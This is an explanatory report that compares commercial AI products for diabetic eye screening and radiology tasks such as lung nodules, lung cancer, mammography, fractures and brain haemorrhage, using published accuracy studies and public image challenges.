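Processing speed should rarely decide a purchase. The slowest product took about 45 seconds per visit, and the team cut its total processing time from 105 days to 15 by running several copies at once. Even at 45 seconds per visit, three such servers running all year could handle England's roughly two million annual visits.

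### The results by product

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It treats the software as a filter, with human graders needed only for people the software does not clear. As planned, a visit counted as flagged if the product itself failed to process it, and the final human grade for the worse eye was the reference standard.

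| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | False alarms among visits without referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | Visits a human must still grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 99.5% | 73.5% |
| Eyenuk EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 39.8% | 99.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Evolucare OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 25.5% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| Artelus DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 44.0% | 98.7% | 49.8% |
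| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 97.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 97.7% | 32.7% |

The paper gives version numbers for only three of the eight products, so a hospital that buys one of the other five cannot be sure it is getting the software the researchers tested.

Most of the variation in sensitivity comes from the mildest referable cases. About three quarters of the referable visits involved mild retinopathy and damage near the macula, the centre of the retina. Sensitivity for this group ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%. For pre-proliferative disease, the next stage, it ranged from 96.7% to 99.8%. Every product found at least 95.8% of the cases of proliferative disease, the most dangerous stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow and can bleed.

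The small differences between those last figures matter because the disease can blind people. OphtAI's product missed about 83 of the 1,978 visits with proliferative disease, and NEC's missed about 10.

Some of the false alarms were correct detections of harmless early damage. At the thresholds in the table, a flag meant that the product had detected retinopathy of any severity, but it counted as a false alarm if the patient didn't need a referral. This explains only part of the difference between products. Among the 131,669 visits at which human graders saw no retinopathy, MONA's product flagged 4.3% and NEC's flagged 61.4%.

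### NEC or MONA?

Of the eight products, NEC's has the highest sensitivity and MONA's has the lowest rate of false alarms. In the London data, NEC's product missed about 320 of the 24,479 referable cases, while MONA's missed about 3,870. But NEC's product raised about 119,000 false alarms, compared with about 23,000 for MONA's. That is about 27 additional false alarms for each additional case detected.

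That trade-off may be worthwhile, since a false alarm here takes a few minutes of a grader's time and doesn't lead to a hospital appointment. A programme with plenty of graders could reasonably prefer NEC's product, which would have removed 26% of visits from the graders' workload, while one short of graders might prefer MONA's, which would have removed 77%.

EyeArt found about 3,430 more cases than MONA's product, with 13 additional false alarms for each extra case. Going from EyeArt to NEC would have found only about 120 more, with roughly 400 additional false alarms for each. Few programmes would accept that many, so EyeArt seems the better choice for most of those that want very high sensitivity.

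The table does not give a single ranking, but some products did worse than a competitor on both sensitivity and false alarms. EyeArt had a higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms than EyeCheckup AI and DRISTi. Remidio's and MONA's products also did better than Retmarker's on both measures, although Retmarker's found slightly more of the proliferative cases. The other five each balance sensitivity and false alarms differently.

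Official criteria do not settle the matter either. The English screening programme expects human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable disease. Only Remidio's product met both standards, with 87.0% and 80.9%. The UK National Screening Committee's review instead selected the products that were as sensitive as human graders: EyeArt, EyeCheckup AI and NEC. The specificity standard exists to prevent needless hospital referrals, so it is arguably too strict for software that sends flagged cases to a human grader.

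Rudnicka wrote in *The case for scaling AI in screening for disease* (2025) that the study did not set out "to declare winners or to validate specific products". NEC nevertheless titled its announcement *NEC Health's AI algorithm validated in landmark Lancet study*. NEC also makes OptoMize, the software that manages most English screening programmes. A programme may find it easier to add a product from a supplier it already uses, which gives NEC another advantage that an accuracy table does not show.

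### Are the products as good as human graders?

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products detected pre-proliferative and proliferative disease at least as well as primary graders. This conclusion depends on which human decision is counted. Primary graders labelled 95.8% of proliferative cases as referable, and all eight products equalled or exceeded that figure. But the graders noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of these cases, which is enough to send the photographs to a second grader.

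The 98.4% figure is the fairer comparison, because the products' flags also meant retinopathy of any severity. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded it. For pre-proliferative disease, the human figure was 99.4%, and only NEC, EyeArt and EyeCheckup AI did better.

The reference standard favours the human graders. A second grader checks only a random 10% of the cases in which the primary grader sees no retinopathy. In the other 90%, the primary grader's opinion automatically becomes the correct answer. Graders also know how well each patient can see, but the products did not receive this information.

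However, graders' mistakes cannot explain most of NEC's false alarms. Rudnicka and colleagues cite evidence that graders miss 11% of mild retinopathy. At that rate, roughly 5,000 of the visits they graded as disease-free would have involved mild damage. NEC's product flagged about 81,000 visits in that disease-free group. MONA's flagged fewer than 6,000, so missed disease could account for a much larger share of its false alarms.

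### Photographs that human graders could not read

Graders could not assess the photographs from 5,622 visits, often because a cataract or a small pupil hid the retina. The programme sends such patients to be examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye. The main results exclude these visits, but Rudnicka and colleagues also calculated sensitivity with them included as cases the software should have flagged. The last column shows how many of these visits the software did flag, calculated from the difference between the two sensitivity figures.

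| Product | Sensitivity without these visits | Sensitivity with them | Unreadable visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 98.2% | 97.8% | 96% |
| NEC | 98.7% | 95.9% | 84% |
| EyeCheckup AI | 95.8% | 92.3% | 77% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 83.5% | 56% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 83.0% | 65% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 80.3% | 51% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 78.5% | 56% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 75.2% | 36% |

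EyeArt now comes first, and MONA's product drops below Retmarker's into last place. MONA's product cleared about 3,600 visits whose photographs trained people had found unreadable. It may have read some of them correctly, but a programme that relied on it alone would not have offered those patients the slit-lamp examination. A product with few false alarms can create less work partly because it clears bad photographs too readily.

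One remedy is to send everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software's result. Rudnicka and colleagues tried this for patients with vision of 6/12 or worse, who must stand six metres from a chart to read what a person with normal sight can read from twelve. The lowest sensitivity among the eight products rose from 83.7% to 87%. Every product then left at least 35% of visits to human graders. For MONA's product, which had left 22.8%, that is an increase of about half, though the researchers call the extra work slight.

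Among the 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, each product missed between 5 and 24 that went on to an urgent referral for retinopathy. The programme only photographed most of the other missed cases again after one, three or six months. Combining the software with an eyesight rule therefore seems considerably safer than the raw sensitivities suggest.

### What a second threshold changed

Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold, intended for more severe disease. Using it lowered both false alarms and sensitivity for referable disease. Sensitivity for pre-proliferative and proliferative disease stayed high for some products but not all.

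NEC's 69.5% and MONA's 13.5% therefore partly reflect the choice of threshold. A programme that mainly wants to catch severe disease should also compare products at their second thresholds. The committee's review assessed the London products only at their first threshold.

### Differences by age and ethnicity

For pre-proliferative and proliferative disease, each product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, though by up to seven in older patients. Rudnicka and colleagues describe this performance as equitable. The description fits severe disease better than referable disease as a whole:

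| Product | Sensitivity: white | Black | South Asian | False alarms: white | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EyeArt v3.0.0 | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

DRISTi missed about 16% of referable cases in Black patients but only 9% in white patients, and Retmarker missed about 20% and 12%. EyeArt's sensitivity hardly varied, but it raised more false alarms for Black patients. This kind of inequality is less harmful because a false alarm leads to an extra human check rather than missed disease.

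Age may explain some of these gaps. White patients were on average almost seven years older than South Asian patients, and DRISTi's false alarm rate rose with age, from 25.4% in patients aged 30 to 44 to 66.4% in those aged 75 and over.

Age made a larger difference than ethnicity for several products. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Counting unreadable photographs lowered the older group's figure to 59.1%. Human graders also do less well with older patients, though the drop is smaller. In data from two London programmes, primary graders recognised 99.4% of active proliferative cases as referable in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest. A programme with many elderly patients should look at the figures for that group before the overall ones.

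### Four products in Tanzania

The London results come from one city, and the eight companies that took part may have better products than the seventeen that did not. A second comparison, published in *Diabetes Care* in August 2026, shows how much the setting can matter. According to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), its researchers identified 26 systems, but only four met the criteria and had makers who agreed to open publication.

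The test used 2,068 photographs of 689 people in the Kilimanjaro region. Graders from the English screening programme supplied the correct answers, and no company had trained its software on the images. Of the 689 people, 379 (55%) had referable retinopathy, compared with 12% of visits in London.

Three of the products had also been in the London study. For a like-for-like comparison, the sensitivities below include photographs that human graders could not read.

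| Product | Sensitivity, Tanzania | Specificity, Tanzania | Sensitivity, London | Specificity, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medios AI (Remidio) | 93.7% | 70.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| SELENA+ | 91.8% | 72.9% | – | – |
| MONA | 89.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% | 86.5% |
| OphtAI | 83.9% | 79.0% | 83.5% | 74.5% |

Of the three products tested in both London and Tanzania, OphtAI had the highest sensitivity and lowest specificity in London, but the lowest sensitivity and highest specificity in Tanzania. The other two were 13 or 14 percentage points more sensitive in Tanzania than in London, and their specificity was about 10 points lower. A different referral threshold for OphtAI would produce this pattern, and the four products did differ in their thresholds. A new version of OphtAI might also produce it, since the two studies were at least several months apart. Different cameras could also have contributed.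 A Tanzanian clinic that wanted high sensitivity and relied on the London ranking would have picked the wrong product.

Without the unreadable photographs, all four products had a sensitivity between 91.2% and 96.6%. Three found all 93 cases of proliferative disease and SELENA+ missed one, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small group. The researchers did not design the study to find the best product, and it had too few patients to do so.

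When the same centre chose software for a Tanzanian trial, it needed a product that worked offline, because rural hospitals have limited internet access. Tanzanian law also restricts sending patients' images abroad, as *Selecting an Artificial Intelligence System for Diabetic Eye Screening in Tanzania* explains. Of the four products in the comparison, Medios AI runs offline as standard and SELENA+ can do so on request. The makers of MONA and OphtAI said only that they could potentially offer offline use. A hospital with an unreliable connection could therefore be down to two of the four products before it compares accuracy.

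### Why the NHS has not yet adopted the software in England

Both comparisons measured stand-alone performance on stored photographs, so neither could show what happens when graders and patients react to the software. If a filter sends a second grader many more images of healthy eyes, the grader may dismiss flags more readily or work more slowly. The UK National Screening Committee's review found no study that had replaced the primary grader with software, kept the later human graders, and compared the final grades with those of the current system.

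Tests on stored photographs also can't measure some benefits of AI screening. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up appointment. An effect that large could prevent more blindness than a few extra points of sensitivity, because detecting a disease only helps patients who are then treated.

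Scotland uses iGradingM to sort photographs before human graders see them, although the review found it less sensitive than human graders. England, Wales and Northern Ireland do not automate this step. The committee rejected automation in 2021 for lack of evidence and received a new proposal in 2024. Its review, dated 25 March 2026, found that some products met the accuracy criteria, but that the criteria for clinical effectiveness and value for money were still unmet. The reviewers found no British cost study published since 2020. Rudnicka and colleagues quote an earlier estimate of £8 million to £10 million in annual savings, but it is based on older software.

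The review recommends a trial in working clinics, with the software either replacing the primary grader or filtering photographs before that grader sees them. It suggests that people check more than the usual 10% of apparently healthy cases, at least at first, and that every centre report results by age, sex and ethnicity. Because companies update their products regularly, monitoring would have to continue after the trial.

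The public consultation on these conclusions closed on 3 August 2026, according to the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee appears to have made no new recommendation by early December, so its position is still that the NHS should not build automated grading into the programme.

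## Independent comparisons of radiology products

Radiology has far more products on sale than eye screening, and independent teams have compared them for lung cancer, breast cancer, fractures, pneumothorax and brain haemorrhage. Most of these comparisons were single-hospital studies. The results consistently show wide differences between products for the same task, but they conflict on whether the software is better than a radiologist.

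### Project AIR

Project AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reviewed) tests radiology products on shared sets of images from Dutch hospitals. In *Validatie en implementatie van commerciële AI-software in de radiologie*, a 2023 NVvR article for Dutch radiologists, Kicky van Leeuwen, who led the project's first study, compared it to the Dutch consumers' association's product tests. Companies with a CE-marked product may enter. According to Project AIR, the software runs in containers on Amazon's cloud servers. The researchers keep the test images confidential so they can repeat the test when a company updates its product.

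The first results appeared in January 2024. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, tested nine of 17 eligible products, seven for finding lung nodules and two for estimating children's bone age. The chest X-rays came from 386 patients at seven hospitals. A chest radiologist used CT scans to decide who had a nodule. Seventeen radiologists and trainees read a random sample of 140 of the chest X-rays for comparison.

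Four of the seven products had a significantly higher AUC than the average human reader. The table combines figures from Diagnostic Imaging with confidence intervals from Oxipit, one of the companies tested. The version numbers come from *A Systematic Review*, which lists them for a study of the same products.

| Product or reader | AUC, all nodules | 95% confidence interval | AUC, very subtle nodules |
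|---|---|---|---|
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1.4.4 | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Annalise Enterprise CXR 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Oxipit ChestEye 2.6 | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.92 | below 0.65 |
| Milvue Suite-SmartUrgences 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.90 | below 0.65 |
| Human readers, average | 0.81 | 0.77 to 0.85 | 0.65 |

The other three products, from Infervision, Siemens Healthineers and VUNO, did not differ significantly from the readers overall.

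The last column matters most to a radiologist who wants help with nodules that are easy to miss. Oxipit's and Milvue's products beat the readers overall but had lower AUCs than the readers for the faintest nodules. Only Lunit's and Annalise's products still beat the readers on those nodules.

Lunit's product also had the highest sensitivity, 89%, against 75% for VUNO's, the next best, and 71% for the readers. Sensitivity and specificity were not available for Annalise's and Oxipit's products, so a hospital could not tell how many patients either would flag. Oxipit's product is meant to report normal X-rays without a radiologist when its confidence is very high. In the company's own study, it had a sensitivity of 99.8% but a specificity of only 28%.

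The comparison with humans is less reliable than the comparison between products, because the readers had no clinical information and used a research website instead of their normal hospital system. A Danish test of four products, published a few months earlier, found that radiologists did better than the software. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists outperform chest x-ray AI* reports that the Danish researchers thought the software's main weakness was that it couldn't use a patient's history and earlier images. The two studies may disagree partly because the Dutch readers also lacked the patient's history.

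The two bone age products were Visiana's BoneXpert and VUNO's Med-BoneAge. Bone age is an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is, which doctors make from an X-ray of the left hand. Three to five experts set the correct answer for each of 326 children. The root mean square error, a type of average that gives large errors extra weight, was 0.57 years for one product, 0.63 for the other and 0.68 for human readers, or about seven to eight months. Neither product differed significantly from the readers. AuntMinnie's article opens by saying that both products fell short, but figures later in the article contradict this. A hospital could reasonably choose between the two by price or ease of installation.

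Project AIR announced two further tests in 2024. Besouw (2024), in *Lung nodule detection on X-ray*, invited companies to enter new products and updated versions for a second round. A month later, Besouw (2024), in *Fracture detection on X-ray*, described a fracture test for which the team was still collecting images from several hospitals. Project AIR does not seem to have published results from either test by early December 2026. Van Leeuwen had warned that companies may already have updated their software by the time a comparison appears. A secret test set helps with this only if somebody reruns the test.

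### The Sheffield study

The Sheffield comparison, published in May 2026, tested lung cancer software on the kind of patients a British hospital would buy it for. Ahmed Maiter and his colleagues used consecutive chest X-rays, one per patient, from 5,235 adults whom family doctors had referred to Sheffield Teaching Hospitals for any reason. The patients' median age was 60. According to the records of the hospital's lung cancer team, 1.6% of them had cancer, including the 1.4% (72 people) whose tumour was visible on the X-ray in retrospect.

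Hall lists the seven products:

- Annalise Enterprise CXR 3.8 (Harrison.ai)
- ChestView 1.5.X (Gleamer)
- InferRead DR Chest 1.0.0.1 (Infervision)
- TechCare Chest 2.1 (Milvue)
- ChestEye 2.6 (Oxipit)
- qXR 4.1 (Qure.ai)
- Rayscape CXR, multiple versions (Rayscape)

All the products have a CE mark, but only qXR has FDA clearance. Oxipit's and Infervision's products had the same version numbers as in Project AIR, while Annalise's had moved from version 3.1 to 3.8.

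The next table shows the range of results for visible, confirmed cancers. Hall does not say which named product produced each figure, so the product with the lowest or highest figure may differ from row to row.

| Measure | Lowest product | Highest product | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 20.8% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Visible cancers found, out of 72 | 15 | 56 | 43 |
| Specificity | 58.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
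| Positive predictive value | 1.5% | 28.4% | about 37% |
| False positives beyond the radiologists' own | 10 | 2,039 | – |

(The radiologists' positive predictive value follows from the other figures. They reported a tumour in 2.2% of the patients, or about 115 people, and 43 of those had a visible, confirmed cancer.)

Three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists' reports did, and four found fewer. Every product also raised more false alarms than the radiologists, so those four were worse on both measures.

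The radiologists had some advantages. Seven chest specialists wrote 91% of the reports, whereas many hospitals have to rely on generalists. Mentioning a possible tumour in a report also usually leads to the tests that confirm it, so tumours the reports missed were less likely to reach the cancer records in time.

The false alarms would matter a great deal if the hospital sent every flagged patient straight to a CT scanner. The researchers estimated that the extra scans, at roughly £120 each, would cost between £1,200 and £244,000, depending on the product. They therefore recommend a product with high specificity for this use. Sensitivity matters more for a product that only moves X-rays up the radiologists' queue, and its specificity can be lower.

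The products also disagreed about which patients to flag. AuntMinnie reports a Fleiss kappa of 0.24. This statistic measures how far several readers agree beyond what chance would produce:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means all the products gave the same answer for every patient, and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance. If two products each flagged 15% of patients at random, they would agree on about 74.5% of patients, mostly by clearing the same people (0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745). With a kappa of 0.24, they would agree on about 81%, which is only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* concludes that hospitals should not treat the products as interchangeable.

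Different thresholds alone can also produce a low kappa. If one product flags 2% of patients and another flags those same patients plus another 40% of all patients, the kappa for the pair is −0.17. Thresholds were probably part of the reason for the low kappa in Sheffield, where specificities ranged from 58.9% to 98.4%, but they cannot be the whole reason, because the products' AUCs also differed.

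Cornelia Schaefer-Prokop and Steven Schalekamp, who both worked on Project AIR, wrote an editorial published with the study. According to AuntMinnie, they argue that researchers need to find out how and why products differ, as well as by how much, and that the profession needs a common framework for such tests. The reason for a difference matters to a buyer. A hospital may be able to change a product's threshold if that is why it misses tumours, but no setting will fix a product that the developer trained on too few images from the hospital's make of X-ray machine. The Sheffield study used only one X-ray system, so it can't separate these explanations.

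### Breast imaging

One of the first comparisons of commercial products was in breast screening. In 2020, Mattie Salim and colleagues in Sweden tested three unnamed products on mammograms of 8,805 women. One had an AUC of 0.956, and the others had 0.922 and 0.920.

A larger Dutch test covered tomosynthesis, the three-dimensional form of mammography. Allegretto's *Commercial algorithms have varying performance for DBT* describes the results, which Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center was due to present in December 2025. The radiologists had recalled 444 women (2.6%) for further tests and found 145 cancers. The researchers then set each of four unnamed products to the same recall rate. The table's last column is calculated from the percentages.

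| Product | AUC | Cancers found at a 2.6% recall rate | Number, out of 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.978 | 83% | 120 |
| B | 0.973 | 73% | 106 |
| C | 0.953 | 47% | 68 |
| D | 0.943 | 32% | 46 |

All four AUCs look excellent, but at the radiologists' recall rate product A found more than twice as many cancers as product D.

The difference nearly disappears at a lenient threshold. For every product, the highest-scoring 20% of examinations contained at least 97% of the cancers. A programme could therefore use any of the four to clear low-risk examinations, as long as people read the remaining 20%, but it should avoid using C or D to decide whom to recall.

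Two features of the test limit these conclusions. It included only cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so a product got no credit for spotting a tumour they had missed. The analysis also covers only 16,916 of the 18,186 examinations, or 93%. Allegretto does not explain why the other 1,270 are missing or how many examinations each product failed to process. If one product caused most of the failures, its AUC would not reflect that.

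Bahl (2026), in *Breast Imaging in Focus*, discusses a comparison of mammography models for both detecting cancer and predicting a woman's near-term risk of it.

### Fractures, pneumothorax and brain haemorrhage

Products for emergency departments have to find urgent problems quickly, often before a specialist has seen the images. *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head* (Morton) reports on three fracture products at a university hospital in Munich. *U.K. group evaluates CE-marked AI tools for pneumothorax accuracy* (Carey, 2025) previews a conference talk by an Oxford team on nine products. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) used head scans from an emergency hospital in Stockholm to test software for detecting bleeding in or around the brain. The Turkish comparison of vendors A and B also covered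 rib and other fractures visible on chest X-rays.

| Condition and source | Design | Size | Products named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractures (Morton) | Prospective, checked against radiology reports or CT | 1,037 adults, 29.6% with a fracture | All three | Sensitivity 60.9% to 79.5%, specificity 90.3% to 93.6% |
| Fractures on chest X-rays (*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*) | Retrospective, checked against CT | 1,707 X-rays, about 128 visible fractures | Neither of two | A more sensitive, B possibly more specific |
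| Pneumothorax (Carey) | Retrospective, checked by two radiologists, with a third for disagreements | 394 X-rays | None of nine | Sensitivity 54.3% to 92.5%, specificity from about 80% |
| Brain haemorrhage (Järlevi and colleagues) | Retrospective, consecutive scans, expert review of suspicious ones | 3,902 scans, 176 with bleeding | One of three | Aidoc: sensitivity 90.3%, specificity 99.0%. Others: 61.4% and 63.6%, 97.2% and 97.5% |

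In Munich, AZmed's Rayvolve had the highest sensitivity and Radiobotics' RBfracture the lowest, with Gleamer's BoneView in between at 75.6%. At these rates, Rayvolve found about 57 more of the roughly 307 patients with a fracture than RBfracture did, but it also raised about 24 more false alarms.

RBfracture missed 39% of the fractures, so its negative results were the least reassuring of the three products. The Munich researchers mistakenly suggested using it to rule out fractures because of its high specificity, but high specificity makes a positive result more trustworthy.

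However, RBfracture's low sensitivity may have come largely from missing old fractures. Fewer than half of the patients with a fracture had an acute one. For all fractures, RBfracture's AUC was 0.772 and the other two products' were at least 0.84. For acute fractures alone, the three products had similar AUCs, between 0.848 and 0.878. An emergency department looking for new injuries therefore has little reason to follow the overall ranking.

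A Finnish test of emergency X-rays supports this reading. In *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection*, Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues (2025) compared BoneView 2.5.1 with RBfracture 2.2.1. Both were highly accurate, and their results showed almost perfect agreement. The researchers counted every doubtful result as positive, which may also have narrowed the gap between the products. Both products had more trouble with subtle injuries, which made up about two thirds of the cases they missed.

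Accuracy figures for research models are a poor guide to how well commercial products detect fractures. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography*, a 2026 review, puts the average sensitivity of commercial products for fractures on CT at 77%, against 88% for non-commercial software. The commercial products may not be worse, because researchers tested all of them on data from outside the developer's own collection but did so for only some of the research models.

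Sensitivity varied more between products in the pneumothorax test than in the Munich one. The most sensitive product missed about one in thirteen cases, and the least sensitive missed nearly half. The companies supplied adjustable thresholds, so different settings may account for part of this variation.

The Stockholm study comes closest to the explanation that Schaefer-Prokop and Schalekamp asked for, because the researchers sorted the false alarms by cause. The product they call AI-A wrongly marked 110 structures as bleeding. Of these, 85 were the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, or a large vein called a sinus. Aidoc's product made that mistake seven times. A radiologist can quickly dismiss a mark on the falx, and AI-A's maker knows what to correct. The third product, AI-B, made more varied errors, and for 17 of them the experts found nothing in the image that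 could have triggered the alarm.

The sensitivities in the Stockholm study are probably somewhat too high. The researchers reviewed only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or product had flagged or found inconclusive. They assumed that the other 3,517 were normal, so a bleed that two radiologists and three products all missed would not lower any of the reported sensitivities.

### Stand-alone accuracy and clinical benefit

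All these rankings measure stand-alone performance, but most of the products are meant to assist a doctor. The main objection to such comparisons is that the most accurate product may not help doctors or patients most. *AI Tools for Radiology* (Visser, 2026) presents a widely used scale with six levels of evidence for medical imaging, in which diagnostic accuracy is only the second level. The third level is the effect on doctors' diagnoses, the fourth is the effect on treatment, the fifth is the effect on patients' health, and the sixth is value for society.

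There is little evidence at the higher levels. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection*, a 2023 review of 21 products, found no study that showed a benefit for patients' health, such as faster recovery. One emergency department introduced BoneView 2.6.0 in February 2025 for night shifts without a radiologist. The hospital had to recall 31 of 13,813 patients (0.22%) because of a wrong diagnosis before the change and 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) after it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Orthopaedists there made so few serious mistakes that even perfect software could hardly have made a large difference.

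Other studies show more benefit, though not yet in patients' health. RBfracture raised clinicians' sensitivity by 11 percentage points without lowering their specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*. AuntMinnie's *AI cuts time for radiologists reporting fractures on x-rays* describes a hospital group that used Rayvolve to move X-rays with fractures up the queue, after which the average wait for a report on them fell from 47.5 hours to 8.5. The second study compared two periods, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Each study tested only one product, and a rival might have done just as well.

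The best reply to the objection is that stand-alone accuracy limits how much a product can help. Software can correct a missed diagnosis only if it flags a patient the doctor overlooked. In the Stockholm data, the first doctor to read each scan, typically a trainee, missed 24 of the 176 bleeds. Aidoc's product found 17 of those 24, but AI-B found only three.

Järlevi and colleagues calculated how much each product would help if doctors accepted every correct flag and dismissed every false one. Aidoc's product would raise the first reader's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, close to the 95.5% of the experienced radiologist who read the scans later. AI-B would raise it only to 88.1%. These figures are upper limits, because real doctors will not react perfectly. The Sheffield researchers warn that radiologists may hesitate to overrule software because they trust it too much or worry about being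 held responsible.

The doctors would also have to review the false alarms. Aidoc's product raised 39, or about two for each additional bleed it found, and AI-B raised 94, or about 31 for each. Doctors who used both would be unlikely to find AI-B more helpful.

Overall sensitivity can still be misleading. AI-B found 64% of all the bleeds but only 13% of those the first reader had missed, because it mostly detected the ones that people see anyway. The second figure is a better guide to a product's value as an assistant. Testers who have the original radiology reports can calculate it without collecting new data, and they should publish it for every product.

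Hospitals can't wait for a clinical trial of every product. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics* covers thirteen studies of commercial fracture software, seven of which used BoneView. A newer product could be better and still have no such study for years. Some hospitals have to choose immediately. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can CE-marked AI software support lung cancer screening?* reports that Germany is introducing national lung cancer screening with mandatory software for detecting and measuring nodules, so every participating centre must pick a product.

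The Sheffield researchers want the next studies to compare how different products affect radiologists' accuracy, patients' health and the running of the service. Testing seven products this way would be expensive. A hospital could use a stand-alone comparison to eliminate the weakest candidates, then have its own radiologists alternate weekly between the best two.

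## Public benchmarks: image challenges and language-model tests

Studies like the one in Sheffield test a few products at a time, and someone must first obtain each company's software. A public benchmark, a shared set of test cases and scoring rules that any developer can use, can cover hundreds of systems within months. But most entrants in image challenges are research models that hospitals cannot buy. Language-model benchmarks include systems that doctors already consult, but their results in 2026 conflicted on which kind of system is best.

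### How an image challenge works

The organiser of an image challenge collects scans with known diagnoses and divides them into a training set and a hidden test set. Developers receive the training set with its diagnoses, build their models on it and submit them. A platform then runs each model on the test set, calculates a single metric for it and ranks the models on a leaderboard.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) has organised image challenges since 2017. Its mammography challenge ran from November 2022 to February 2023 on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. RSNA counted 2,146 competitors in 1,687 teams, and the eight best teams shared $50,000. Emory University in Atlanta and BreastScreen Victoria in Australia supplied about 11,000 training images, according to RSNA (2025), and teams could add other public data. Volunteer experts reviewed the winning programs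 to confirm the results.

An organiser can judge the final entries separately to stop teams from gradually fitting their models to the hidden cases. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* describes an earlier contest, the DREAM challenge, which had a leaderboard phase from November 2016 to March 2017 and then a validation phase until May. One part of the contest also gave the models each woman's risk factors and any earlier mammograms, which a radiologist would normally have.

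### What the mammography entries achieved

Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and her colleagues tested 1,537 working entries from the RSNA challenge on 10,830 single-breast examinations from 5,415 women. Pathology results confirmed the cancers, and the women without cancer had at least a year of follow-up. The sensitivities and specificities below come from Allegretto's *Algorithms from RSNA's AI mammography challenge perform well*. The other columns show the results these rates would give in 10,000 examinations if 2% involved cancer, the prevalence that the published rates imply.

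| Entry | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 9,800 | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all entries | 27.6% | 98.7% | 55 | 127 | 0.29 |
| Best single entry | 48.6% | 99.5% | 97 | 49 | 0.56 |
| Best three combined | 60.7% | 98.8% | 121 | 118 | 0.55 |
| Best ten combined | 67.8% | 97.8% | 136 | 216 | 0.49 |

A typical entry missed nearly three quarters of the cancers, partly because of the choice of thresholds, which Chen said favoured a high positive predictive value and high specificity.

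The combinations did better because the models found different cancers, which surprised the researchers. Together, the best ten came close to an average screening radiologist in Europe or Australia. They also shared some mistakes. All ten missed a 6-millimetre invasive cancer in a 69-year-old woman and flagged a harmless area in a 58-year-old.

The last column shows how a contest's metric can conflict with what a clinic needs. Kaggle ranked the entries by a variant of the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

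F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The best single entry has a higher ordinary F1 score than the combination of ten. The combination finds 39 more cancers but raises 167 more false alarms, about four for each additional cancer. A screening programme might well accept those extra false alarms, but a team trying to win the contest would not, because they lower its score.

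### Why challenges seldom settle a purchase

The RSNA challenge gave researchers a shared set of labelled mammograms that they can still use, and many teams made their models open source. It also scored more than a thousand models on the same cases by the same rules, far more than any comparison of products has covered. Chen told Allegretto that the challenge showed teams could build strong models with open data and limited computing power.

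The ranking is of little use to a hospital that wants to buy software. The winners were teams such as Avengers and Racers, and their programs do not come with regulatory approval, updates or technical support. A company that already sells a mammography product has little reason to enter, because it could finish behind hundreds of amateurs and does not need a contest result to get its product approved.

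Results also varied between the two sources of test images. Allegretto reports a sensitivity of 52% on the American mammograms and 68.1% on the Australian ones.

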